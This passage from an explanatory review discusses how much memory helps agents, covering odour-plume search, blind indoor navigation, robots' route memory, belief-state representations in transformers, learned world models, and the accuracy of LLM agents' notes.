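The time since the last whiff is good evidence of that. Suppose that a searcher inside the plume has a 10% chance of a whiff at each step, that there are no whiffs outside, and that the searcher leaves the plume after 20% of whiffs. After *n* blanks, the probability that it is outside is

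0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ)

This passes one half at the 14th blank, or at the 28th if the chance of a whiff inside the plume is only 5%. In this simplified case, a clock holds all the information from the past about whether the searcher is still in the plume. The right time to start looking for the plume again depends on how long blanks usually last.

*Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence* (Rando, James and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dependence in trained agents. The agents had no map and no model of the plume, but they knew the wind direction. Each agent used a window of recent odour readings to calculate how often it had smelled anything and how strong the smell had been. The researchers sorted these two quantities into 15 combinations and added a "void" state for windows with no odour. The agents learned by trial and error what to do in each combination. In the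 void state, they retraced their recent steps and then wandered at random.

The agents started from about 43,000 positions and had up to 5,000 steps each time to find the source. The table gives the fraction of trials in which they found it, and the average ratio of the shortest possible time to the time taken, with failures counted as zero.

| Memory window (steps) | Success rate | Shortest time ÷ actual time |
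|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.38 |

With a window of one step, agents treated every gap in the plume as a sign that they had left it. Agents with a window of 50 steps ignored the gaps but took up to 50 steps to notice when they had actually left. The best window was about 20 steps. Gaps lasted 10 steps on average, but their length varied widely. An agent whose window was set to the length of its latest gap did nearly as well as one with the best fixed window, and this didn't require measuring the plume first.

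Agents improved further when they could learn what to do in the void state, using a clock that counted up to 50 steps since they entered it. They learned to continue upwind for about six steps and then cast from side to side. At a typical moment, 26% of these agents were in the void state, without a scent, compared with at least 40% of agents that retraced their steps or wandered at random. Merging the 15 odour combinations into one reduced performance, so the frequency and strength of recent whiffs were useful in addition to the clock.

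### A clock and a sense of the wind

Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, reduced the memory of odour to a clock alone. Their agent knows how many steps have passed since its last whiff, up to a limit of 500. It has to estimate the wind direction for itself, from a running average of local readings:

new estimate = e^(−1/τ) × old estimate + (1 − e^(−1/τ)) × latest reading

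The wind-memory time τ controls how quickly the agent forgets past wind readings. For each value of the clock, the agent learns whether to move upwind, downwind or to either side, relative to its estimate of the wind direction.

In a mild wind, about as strong as the turbulent fluctuations, these agents found the source in about 90% of searches. A hand-written version of cast-and-surge succeeded in 50–70%, even after the researchers tuned the width of its casts. In a stronger wind, the agents succeeded in at least 93% of searches and cast-and-surge in about 80%. Both policies had the same clock and wind estimate, so the difference measures how well they used their memory. Measuring the value of having that memory would require a reactive agent in the same plume.

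The wind-memory time had almost no effect on success in a mild wind, but it changed how the agents moved. With a long memory, they had an accurate estimate of the upwind direction and made broad, regular sweeps across the wind. With a memory of one step, their estimate changed with every gust. Moving sideways relative to such an estimate produces a random walk across the plume, and the agents had learned to search that way. Policies trained with one memory time did worse when run with a very different one.

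Recurrent networks can learn what to keep from recent experience. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, trained such networks to find an odour source in the swirling wake behind a cylinder. At each step an agent sensed the odour's concentration, the direction in which it increased, and the speed of the flow. In one set of conditions, agents with a memory of five readings succeeded in 0.2% of 1,000 searches, and agents with ten succeeded in 84.7%. Across a range of conditions, the success rate was near zero with fewer than about six readings, peaked at around ten, and declined slowly with longer memories. The peak ranged from 50–60% to about 99%, depending on the flow and how often the agents took readings.

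Zhao and colleagues attribute the threshold to the time an agent needs to complete a few casts after losing the scent. But they trained the network on sequences as long as its memory, so very short sequences may have made the task hard to learn as well as to perform. The increase in success from 0.2% to 84.7% would then overstate the value of memory, because a well-designed rule without memory might succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

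### Why old wind readings can mislead

The wind-memory time mattered much more when Piro and colleagues removed the average wind. In this "isotropic" turbulence, air moves in every direction equally often, so no direction is upwind for long. Success peaked at memory times of about 3 to 7 steps, where agents beat a systematic spiral search. Agents with the longest memories did worse than the spiral.

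Even without a steady wind, the local flow keeps roughly the same direction for a short time, which gives some indication of where a recent whiff came from. A single reading of the flow also picks up smaller, incoherent movements, and averaging several readings helps to cancel them. But old readings come from eddies that have since turned or moved on. Readings at least 7 steps old make up 25% of the estimate when the memory time is 5 steps and 79% when it is 30, so with the longer memory the agent steers mostly by outdated flow directions.

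A simplified calculation shows how this produces a peak. Suppose that the coherent part of the flow has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, and that each reading adds independent noise with three times the variance of the coherent part. The table shows how closely the running average follows the present flow.

| Wind-memory time (steps) | Correlation with the present flow |
|---|---|
| 0 (latest reading only) | 0.50 |
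| 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.29 |

These values are only illustrative, but they show that a long average can be worse than no memory. This doesn't contradict the proof that free information cannot hurt. The old readings still carry a little information, so the best possible estimate in this example gives them small weights. They make the estimate worse only when a fixed rule gives them too much weight. In a steady wind, the average direction doesn't change, so old readings stay relevant and a longer memory gives a better estimate.

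How far back an agent should remember therefore depends on how quickly the hidden variable changes and how noisy each observation is, as it did for the simulated foragers that learned about their habitat. The relevant time for odour is the usual length of a blank, and for wind without a steady direction it is how long the flow stays coherent. Piro and colleagues found that whiffs in their isotropic plume stayed correlated for about 7 steps, close to the best wind-memory time of about 5 steps. They set the memory time themselves and trained a separate policy for each value, so the experiment shows which memory time is best but not whether an agent would learn to use it.

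### How much of the value of position can simple memory recover?

An agent that knew the source's position would always succeed and would take the shortest path, for a speed ratio of 1. In Rando and colleagues' results, increasing the window from 1 step to 20 raised success from 79% to 95%, roughly three-quarters of the possible improvement. It raised the speed ratio from 0.14 to 0.50, roughly two-fifths of the possible improvement. An agent with two summaries of recent odour thus seems to get much of the benefit of knowing the source's position for finding the source at all, but less of the benefit for finding it quickly.

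Even the best memory could not match perfect knowledge of position, so these fractions understate how close the agents came to what was achievable. But the agents with a one-step window mostly wandered at random when they smelled nothing, and a better reactive policy would leave less for memory to add. As with the foraging animal that used its energy reserves, a crude summary of the past can be nearly as useful as an explicit estimate, though nobody has measured the remaining gap as precisely here.

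Success rates from different studies can't fill that gap, because the tasks were too different.

| Memory | Flow | What the agent knows or senses | Success rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 odour readings | Plume in a steady wind | Odour strength; true wind direction | 95% | 79% for a one-step window |
| Clock and wind estimate | Two-dimensional turbulence, mild wind | Odour or no odour; local wind | about 90% | 50–70% for cast-and-surge |
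| Ten readings in a recurrent network | Wake of a cylinder | Odour strength and gradient; local flow | 84.7% in one set of conditions; from 50–60% to about 99% in others | 0.2% for five readings in the same conditions as the 84.7% |

This table doesn't show that a window is better than a clock, because the test conditions differed. Agents with the window had ten times as long to find the source and knew the true wind direction. Agents with the clock always started on a whiff, whereas those with the window could start anywhere the odour ever reached. The recurrent networks had the richest observations but were tested in a different kind of flow. These success rates also can't be compared with the results for belief maps, which are mostly average search times in yet other flows. Rando and colleagues call for comparisons on a common set of data. The most useful comparison would test a planner,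 infotaxis, a clock and the best reactive policy in the same plume, from the same starting points.

### Where simple rules lose most

Simple rules are weakest when the searcher is far from the plume. Rando and colleagues' agents had to start within the area the odour sometimes reached, because they could infer from a long series of blanks only that they had lost the scent. A searcher with a map can use each blank to rule out some places and so find the plume. Piro and colleagues' agents also failed mostly when they started near the plume's edge. Rando and colleagues' agents that had learned to cast had trouble if they overshot the source, because they rarely turned back downwind.

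A moving source poses a different problem because a scent shows where the source was, not where it is going. Carbone, Piro and colleagues (2026), in *Olfactory pursuit*, simulated a searcher and a target that moved at the same speed on a 51 × 51 grid. The searcher held a belief over more than 10,000 combinations of target position and direction. It also knew how often the target tended to turn, so it could use a transition model to update its belief between whiffs.

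When the target turned often and so stayed in roughly the same area, infotaxis was close to the best policy. When the target kept going in one direction for about 25 steps at a time, infotaxis did little better than a random search that ignored odour. A rule that gave most of its weight to intercepting the target, and a little to reducing uncertainty, improved search time by about 70%. All these searchers except the random one had the same belief, so the improvement came from using it better. But a searcher with only a clock could not follow such a rule, because it has nowhere to store the target's direction.

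Real insects appear to remember more than the time since the last whiff. Rockefeller University's *Flies use directional memory to track a scent* describes experiments in which fruit flies followed a plume by weaving in and out along its edge. Each time a fly crossed the edge, it stored a direction that let it steer back even after it had lost the odour. This behaviour depended on the central complex, a brain region used for navigation. A stored direction takes far less memory than a map, but it spares the fly some of the casting that an agent must do to find the plume again if it remembers only the time since the last whiff.

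## Navigation without sight: maps in an agent's memory

An odour searcher can manage without a map partly because moving upwind is usually right while the scent lasts. Inside a building, heading straight for the goal often leads into a wall, and the route around it may first lead away from the goal. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross unfamiliar buildings without any direct sense of where the walls were, then examined what the agents' memory contained.

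### Crossing a building blind

The agents moved through simulated 3D copies of real buildings. In each episode, an agent had to stop within 0.2 metres of a goal point, such as one 5 metres north and 2 metres west of its start. It could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it had up to 2,000 steps. At every step it received the goal's coordinates, its exact position and heading relative to the start, and its last action. It had no camera and no sense of touch. The agent therefore never had to work out where it was, and the main hidden variable was the layout of the building.

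Each agent was an LSTM trained by reinforcement learning for about 2 billion steps in 483 buildings. It earned 1 for each metre it moved closer to the goal, measured along the shortest walkable path, lost 1 for each metre it moved away, earned 2.5 for stopping at the goal and lost 0.001 per step. Training did not directly reward mapping.

Wijmans and colleagues tested the agents on 1,008 trips in 18 new buildings. They measured success rate and path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, or zero for a failed trip.

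| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, in new buildings | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following algorithm, told which way to turn | 100% | 46% |
| Sighted (depth camera), in new buildings | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Blind, trained and tested in one building | 100% | 99% |

The sighted agent, which other researchers had trained on more buildings, was no more likely to reach the goal but took much shorter paths. The wall-following algorithm, one of a family called Bug algorithms, heads straight for the goal, follows any wall it meets, and leaves the wall once it has got around it. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to turn left or right at a wall. Even when Wijmans and colleagues gave it the better direction each time, it took longer paths than the blind agent.

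A Bug algorithm needs to know its position. According to *Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies Using Gated Recurrent Units In NEAT* (2019), plain wall-following can circle for ever in a building with loops or disconnected sections. The wall-following procedure in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) steers by current range-sensor readings and tracks only which phase of the manoeuvre the robot is in. A blind agent has no such readings and can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and comparing its new position with the previous one, so it must remember its previous position even to follow a wall.

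The trained agents spent most of each trip near a wall, although their reward favoured quick arrival. Agents trained in a single building with a fixed coordinate system did not do this. They took almost perfect routes there but never reached the goal in a new building. Value-of-information theory predicts this difference. Training in a single building can store the layout in the agent's fixed parameters, so the agent needs only its position and goal to choose the best move. In a new building, it can learn the layout only from its own movements and collisions.

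### A thousand steps of memory

To find out how far back the agents' memory reached, Wijmans and colleagues limited trained agents to their most recent *k* observations. With only the current observation, agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until *k* was about 1,000, and in that many steps an agent travels 89 metres on average.

The near-zero score came from agents that had learned to rely on their full history, so it does not show how well the best reactive policy could do. Agents trained with a limited memory window from the start did better, but even with a window of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory. Long windows also made training harder, so missing information may not explain the whole shortfall.

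### Giving one agent's memory to another

A record of a building's layout should be more useful on a second trip than on the first. After a blind agent had reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final memory into a second blind agent, trained separately to use such memories. The second agent had the same start and goal. Neither agent had been in the building during training, so the second agent's initial information about the layout came from the first agent's memory.

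The second agent's path efficiency was 85%, compared with 62.9% for the first, but the transplanted memory explains only part of the difference. The second trip took place only if the first had succeeded, and excluding failures would by itself raise the first agent's average to about 66%. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave some second agents a blank memory and others the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. Agents with a trained agent's memory beat both control groups by 13 points in efficiency and 4 points in success rate, which puts the controls' efficiency at about 72%. Since perfect routes would score 100%, the memory of one trip provided nearly half of the efficiency that full knowledge of the building could have added.

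The transplanted memory was just as useful for the return trip from goal to start, so it held more than a list of moves to repeat. Much of the gain came from cutting out detours, where the first agent had left its route and looped back. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% included at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps. On a measure of how well the second agent avoided the first one's detours, agents with a trained memory scored 0.52 on the outward trip, compared with 0.21 and 0.23 for the controls.

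The second agent also crossed floor the first had never visited. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the first one's, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory included inferences about unvisited space. But 0.32 metres is little more than one step, and they give no figure for the controls, which would also have strayed from the first agent's path. In a separate test, the second agent could still often complete trips of up to 5 metres from memory when they withheld its position and heading.

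### Walls, collisions and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues next trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by the area it shared with the true plan, divided by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. When the agent had followed one wall, the plan often included a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent had not touched the second wall, so this guess must depend on what buildings are usually like, which the decoding network could have learned during its own training.

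A linear probe of the agent's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last move had caused a collision. With only 10 of the memory's 3,072 values, it was still 96% accurate. Those 10 values fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for successful forward moves and two for turns. The researchers compared the probe only with random guessing, which would be right half the time. They do not report its accuracy on an untrained network, which might also retain enough about the last two positions to reveal a collision.

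The researchers tested what agents forget by training networks to work out, from an agent's memory, where it had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a network given memory from a different trip. Errors were larger for places on detours than elsewhere, and the researchers conclude that agents forget detours.

Their method may exaggerate this forgetting. They divided each error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions. A detour loops back on itself, which tends to make that distance smaller and the relative error larger. A network with incomplete information will also tend to predict a typical path, so its errors will tend to be larger on detours.

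### What is a map worth on a single trip?

We can use the reward to estimate what the agent gains by remembering a dead end. Moving away from the goal cancels the reward for moving towards it, so before discounting, the progress rewards add up to the same total on every successful route. A detour therefore reduces the return only through discounting and the small penalty per step. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, an average detour of 101 steps multiplies the reward the agent has yet to receive by 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 0.36.

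Suppose that an agent has backed out of a dead end to a junction where one of two branches is open. Let V be its expected return if it takes the open branch. An agent that remembers which branch is blocked can expect V. If it forgets and chooses at random on every visit, its expected return U satisfies

U = ½V + ½ × 0.36 × U

if we ignore rewards gained and lost inside the detour. This gives U = 0.61V, so one bit of memory is worth 39% of the remaining return. Once the agent has that bit, the shape of the dead end has no further value for this trip.

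A wall-follower can avoid re-entering the dead end without storing even that bit, because keeping the wall on the same side takes it out of the dead end and past the entrance. On a single trip, a map therefore adds value mainly when the agent has left the wall or must choose between places it has already explored. The map can't show what lies behind a wall the agent has never reached, except by analogy with other buildings.

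The trained agents beat the wall-following algorithm by 17 points, which is consistent with some use of a map but doesn't measure the map's value. Training could also have taught the agents better general rules that need little memory, such as when to leave a wall. A better comparison would be with a trained agent that receives its position and its latest collision but can store only a few bits.

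Forgetting the inside of a detour is compatible with the theory, because those details are useless for the rest of the trip. But the theory predicts forgetting only if storing the details is penalized or takes up space the agent needs for something else. Training did not penalize memory, and nobody has shown that these agents were short of space. The theory also doesn't explain why they retained so much about the successful part of the route, which an agent on a single trip seldom needs again. The second agents could use that information in either direction.

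### A map, or a record of the path?

A blind agent can learn about a particular building only from where it has been and where it has collided. The layout information in its memory could therefore be a by-product of tracking positions and collisions. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. The question is whether the agent's memory contains a map in this sense or only a record from which another network can build one.

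The collision probe fits the second reading, since it concerns only the latest move. The floor plans fit either reading, because the decoding network could have drawn them from a list of positions. Researchers would need to train the same decoder on an explicit list of positions and collisions, and see whether it drew the floor plans as well, to separate the two readings.

The second agents' shortcuts are better evidence that the information is in a usable form, but training could have taught them to find where a recorded path returns to itself and leave out the loop. The forgetting of detours counts more directly against a plain record, which would preserve detours as well as anything else of the same age, but this result is also the most vulnerable to the measurement problems above.

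None of these experiments shows that the first agent used a map on its own trip. Only the test with limited windows changed that agent's memory, and it removed all older information at once. The results also don't show that reward teaches agents to track their position, because a sensor supplied it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foraging agents had no position sensor, and probes could not decode position from their memory unless the agents were also trained to predict it. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that recurrent units designed for spatial memory improve long-distance navigation. This also suggests that reward does not teach agents with ordinary recurrent units all the spatial memory that would help them.

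### Changing what an agent remembers

A stronger test of whether an agent uses its memory is to alter one remembered fact and see whether the agent changes its route. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* with a four-legged robot that had no camera or range sensor. The robot walks into a blocked branch, backs out and later has to choose between branches at a junction. A recurrent network summarizes sensor readings from its body, such as joint torques and acceleration, in 32 numbers. The part of the system that chooses the route receives only this summary and the current navigation data.

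In simulation, the researchers created 100 pairs of episodes in which the robot reached the junction in the same position and at the same speed, but had found different branches blocked. Yamin and colleagues' theorem describes this situation, where the same visible state calls for different actions. With its memory intact, the robot always chose the open branch. When the researchers reset the memory, the robot chose the open branch 49% of the time, no better than chance. When they inserted the memory from the other episode in the pair, the robot always walked into the branch blocked in its own maze, which shows that the remembered fact controlled the choice.

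Feng and colleagues also compared different kinds of memory, including on a layout with a longer detour before the second choice.

| Memory | Chose the open branch | Escaped after a longer detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0% |
| Last half-second | 5% | 0% |
| Short window | 86% | 20% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 93% | 57% |
| Recurrent network with the 32-number summary | 100% | 95% |

The first two rows overstate the value of remembering the blocked branch, because those robots rarely got back to the junction to make a second choice. The other rows show that remembering the same fact takes a more durable memory when the detour is longer. Even with the best memory, the robot chose correctly 70% of the time with a 20-second delay and no better than chance with a 30-second delay.

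The researchers trained the summary to match that of a teacher network, which had a map of the walls the robot had touched, so reward alone did not produce this memory. When they gave the teacher a map of every wall, the robot's success at the junction fell from 100% to 81%, apparently because the teacher's choices now depended on facts the robot could not sense. On a real robot, the system with the summary succeeded in 87% of 30 trials, compared with 33% for the ordinary recurrent network.

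Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, intervened on the memory of an agent that had learned from reward without such a teacher. The agent saw a 3 × 3 area of a 10 × 10 maze. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its memory intact, so what it learned on one trip could shorten the next. It normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they inserted the memory components most closely related to the best route, it took about 50, even if they randomized all the others. When they randomized those components and kept the rest, it again took about 250.

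These components clearly influenced the agent's movements, but they may have encoded a route rather than a map. Li and Liu selected them because they correlated with path shapes, and a route is all an agent needs when the start and goal stay the same. Changing the goal while keeping the memory would show whether the agent could use that memory to plan a different route.

### When the agent can see

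A sighted agent can see nearby walls, so the theory predicts that it gains less from remembering them than a blind agent does. Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from the memory of agents with depth cameras and got mixed results. Plans decoded from a trained agent's memory scored slightly worse than those from an untrained agent's on the overlap measure (40.1% versus 42.9%), but better on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked areas (61.8% versus 53.1%).

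Sight is a weaker substitute for memory when the agent doesn't know where its goal is, because its camera doesn't show which other rooms it has already searched. *VLingNav* (2026) describes a navigation agent that uses vision and language and keeps a record of what it has seen. Without its memory module, its success at finding objects fell from 50.1% to 15.4%, and it often went in circles or returned to dead ends.

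## Agents built on models trained to predict

The agents described so far learned from reward, though a few also learned to predict or imitate. Many current agents begin as language models. Developers first train a network to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, then train it on reward. By the time reward training starts, the network may already track hidden variables that would never have been worth tracking for the reward alone.

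### What a better prediction is worth

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Let X be the next token, Y the information the model already uses, and Z some further information from earlier text. The lowest possible average loss is H(X | Y) without Z and H(X | Y, Z) with it, so

value of Z for the next prediction = H(X | Y) − H(X | Y, Z) = I(X; Z | Y)

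Mutual information is therefore the exact value of a cue for prediction, as it was for desert plants when every mismatch was fatal. Information improves prediction whenever it changes any of the predicted probabilities, even if the best action stays the same.

In the earlier guessing task, where each look at a fixed variable was right 70% of the time, remembering one earlier look did not help an agent guess the variable, but it would slightly help a network predict the next look. Based on the current look alone, the probability that the next one will match it is 0.58. If the network also remembers an earlier look, that probability is 0.64 when the two looks agree and 0.5 when they disagree. Remembering the earlier look therefore saves an average of 0.014 bits per prediction.

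A hidden variable can also be worth tracking because it improves a prediction many tokens later. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state for text as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the past itself does. A recurrent network must carry such a summary forward, because it cannot recover what it drops. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. A transformer can return to those tokens when a distinction starts to matter, so under the theory, working out that distinction early has less value.

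A summary of an agent's history can be perfect for predicting observations and still lack information the agent may need. Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that two histories can lead to the same observations but different rewards. Training a model only to predict observations provides no training signal for telling such histories apart.

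### A fractal in a transformer's activity

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) provided the first detailed evidence that transformers compute beliefs, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states, chosen to be simple enough that the researchers could calculate the belief exactly. One process, Mess3, moves among three hidden states and emits A, B or C at each step. A belief about it is three probabilities, one for each state, that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

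The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer for every possible input and used linear regression to map them onto the beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The match improved gradually during training, and when they fitted the regression on only 20% of inputs, it held for the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

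Mess3 can't show whether the network computes a belief or only its next prediction, because different beliefs in this process imply different next-token probabilities. In other processes, different beliefs can imply the same next-token probabilities. Suppose a process endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer can't tell which of the two was the random digit. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 1 in 4 chance of being 0 in the second.

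Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's hidden state, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The 31% figure is low partly because the researchers fitted the regression to beliefs. The 95% figure is the main evidence that the network kept beliefs with the same next-token prediction separate, because a network that had merged them could not have produced it.

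The regression worked for this process only when it used all the layers together. The final layer only has to encode the next prediction, so it can discard distinctions that matter for later predictions. The researchers did not test whether the network uses these beliefs.

### How far the result extends

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 approximates the updates anyway. Its attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. In one version of Mess3, the weight of a correction is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, so a token five steps back has 5% of the current token's weight. The correlation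 between the process's current and past states decays at the same rate. The next part of the network converts the sum into something close to the correct belief.

A short window of recent tokens can sometimes replace a belief about the hidden state. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a single process with three hidden states. Its output closely matched that of the best linear predictor using the last eight observations, and extending the window beyond about six observations made little difference. They also tested 12 pretrained language models on 75 hidden processes. With enough text to learn from, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible, but no single method explained how. Some early layers contained information about the process that later layers did not use.

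When several hidden variables change independently, tracking them separately takes far fewer dimensions than tracking them jointly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small processes into one stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 10 in total. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, so that separate beliefs gave worse predictions, networks still learned separate beliefs first and added the missing dimensions slowly. Information about the dependence had value from the start, so its value alone doesn't determine when a network learns it.

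Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. As a language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, with a 5% chance after each token of switching to a neighbouring direction. A small transformer then learned to predict the resulting text. A probe of its activity identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. Each token provided only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the direction, so the transformer had learned to track a variable with a small effect on each prediction. A probe of a transformer trained on unaltered text also beat chance, so some of this accuracy did not depend on the planted variable.

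Real training text also comes from many sources, so a model has to infer which source a given text came from. Simplex (2025), a research organisation that studies beliefs in neural networks, makes this point in a progress report.

### Enough of the board

In the board game Othello, the full record of moves determines the position of every disc, but no single move does. Researchers trained transformers on these records and found that probes could recover the board from the models' activations, which many took as evidence of a world model. How well a probe worked depended on whether it labelled discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Other researchers examined the computations inside such a model and described them as a "bag of heuristics".

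Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled games, and had it label the rest. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that organizes games by board should label two games the same when they reach the same board, and often label them differently when they reach different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

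The networks seemed instead to group boards by which moves were legal. After further training to reconstruct the board, Mamba networks, which are recurrent, often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves.

Their simplest task shows why this might be enough. An agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, choosing at random among the legal moves. All three moves are equally likely at each of the middle positions, so telling those positions apart does not improve the next prediction. Telling them apart does improve later predictions, but a transformer can recount the moves when it needs to. The transformer's top prediction was always legal, yet it scored only 0.48 and 0.68 on the two properties.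 An LSTM, which must carry its position forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The theory would predict this difference, although the two designs differ in other ways too.

The theory has more difficulty explaining the results for the Mamba networks, which can't reread earlier moves. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later, so a network that treats them as the same should eventually make errors. Perhaps the networks did make those errors, or perhaps they stored the whole board in a form that brief further training could not reveal. Vafa and colleagues' test shows which distinctions a network readily applies to a new task, so it can miss others that the network has stored.

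### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends on the masses of the planet and sun and the distance between them, but these predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that matched the force predictions and found a different, meaningless one for each sample of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

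This law was of little use for the network's training task. In half of the sequences, successive positions were six months apart, and a planet with Earth's orbit travels halfway round its sun in that time. The force at one moment is of little direct help in predicting a position six months later, while fitting an ellipse to earlier positions works well. The force is also proportional to the planet's mass, which barely affects the orbit if the sun is much heavier. The comparison model received the masses directly, whereas the transformer would have had to infer them from very small effects. The transformer's failure is therefore weak evidence against the idea that networks learn what is valuable for their training task.

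In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found other obstacles. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, and even after training it represented only roughly which symbols stood for nearby places. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors. Their transformers fitted ellipses when given a long history of positions, but when the researchers limited attention to the most recent positions, the networks' activity came to represent forces.

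This fits the theory well, because a shorter memory made a transition model more valuable. Given a long history, a network can predict the next position by extending the curve, so calculating the force adds little. Given only the last two positions, it can't fit an ellipse and has to work out how the planet is accelerating. Liu and colleagues' simulated orbits also contained more positions per circuit, about 31 for a medium-sized orbit, so the force at one moment was a better guide to the next position.

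### Objects on and off the screen

Some agents train inside learned simulators, which predict what a game or camera will show after each action. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the score and the paddle's position almost exactly and the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.81 to 0.85. But these are visible on the screen, so the results don't show that the simulators model hidden state. Probing for the ball's velocity, which no single frame shows, would be a better test.

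Zhang also shifted one simulator's activity in the directions the probes had found, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. Larger shifts in almost any direction might do the same, so this is only weak evidence that the simulator uses these variables.

Objects outside the camera's view are hidden, and remembering them helps prediction if they may come back. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested FloWM, a simulator trained to predict camera frames of a room with sliding blocks. After 70 frames, it received only the camera's movements for the next 70 steps. A probe with access to its entire memory then located 89% of the out-of-view blocks exactly, compared with less than 0.1% by chance. A simpler probe that read one memory cell at a time located 66%. The larger probe may itself have done some of the computation needed to locate the blocks.

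FloWM has five built-in velocities, one for standing still and one for each direction along the room's two axes. When blocks moved diagonally, it located only 11% of the blocks that were out of view, even after further training on diagonal motion. The positions of these blocks were just as useful for predicting later frames, so the failure came from limits on what the network could readily represent.

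### When beliefs and actions come apart

Language agents often keep their beliefs as written notes, which researchers can check against the true state of the world. Song and Cai (2026) did this in *Ask the World Before Acting* with agents based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The agents worked in simulated worlds where objects moved, routes closed and tools became unavailable, so correct notes could go out of date.

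In tasks about places and objects, belief accuracy fell below a threshold an average of 2.42 steps before the agent's actions began to fail, but the median lead was zero. Beliefs failed first in 49% of cases, actions failed first in 1.3%, and both failed at the same step in the rest. The lead is hard to interpret because belief accuracy was often near or below the threshold from the start. In tasks with tools, actions failed first about half the time. One wrong belief about a tool can make an action fail even when most of the agent's other beliefs are correct.

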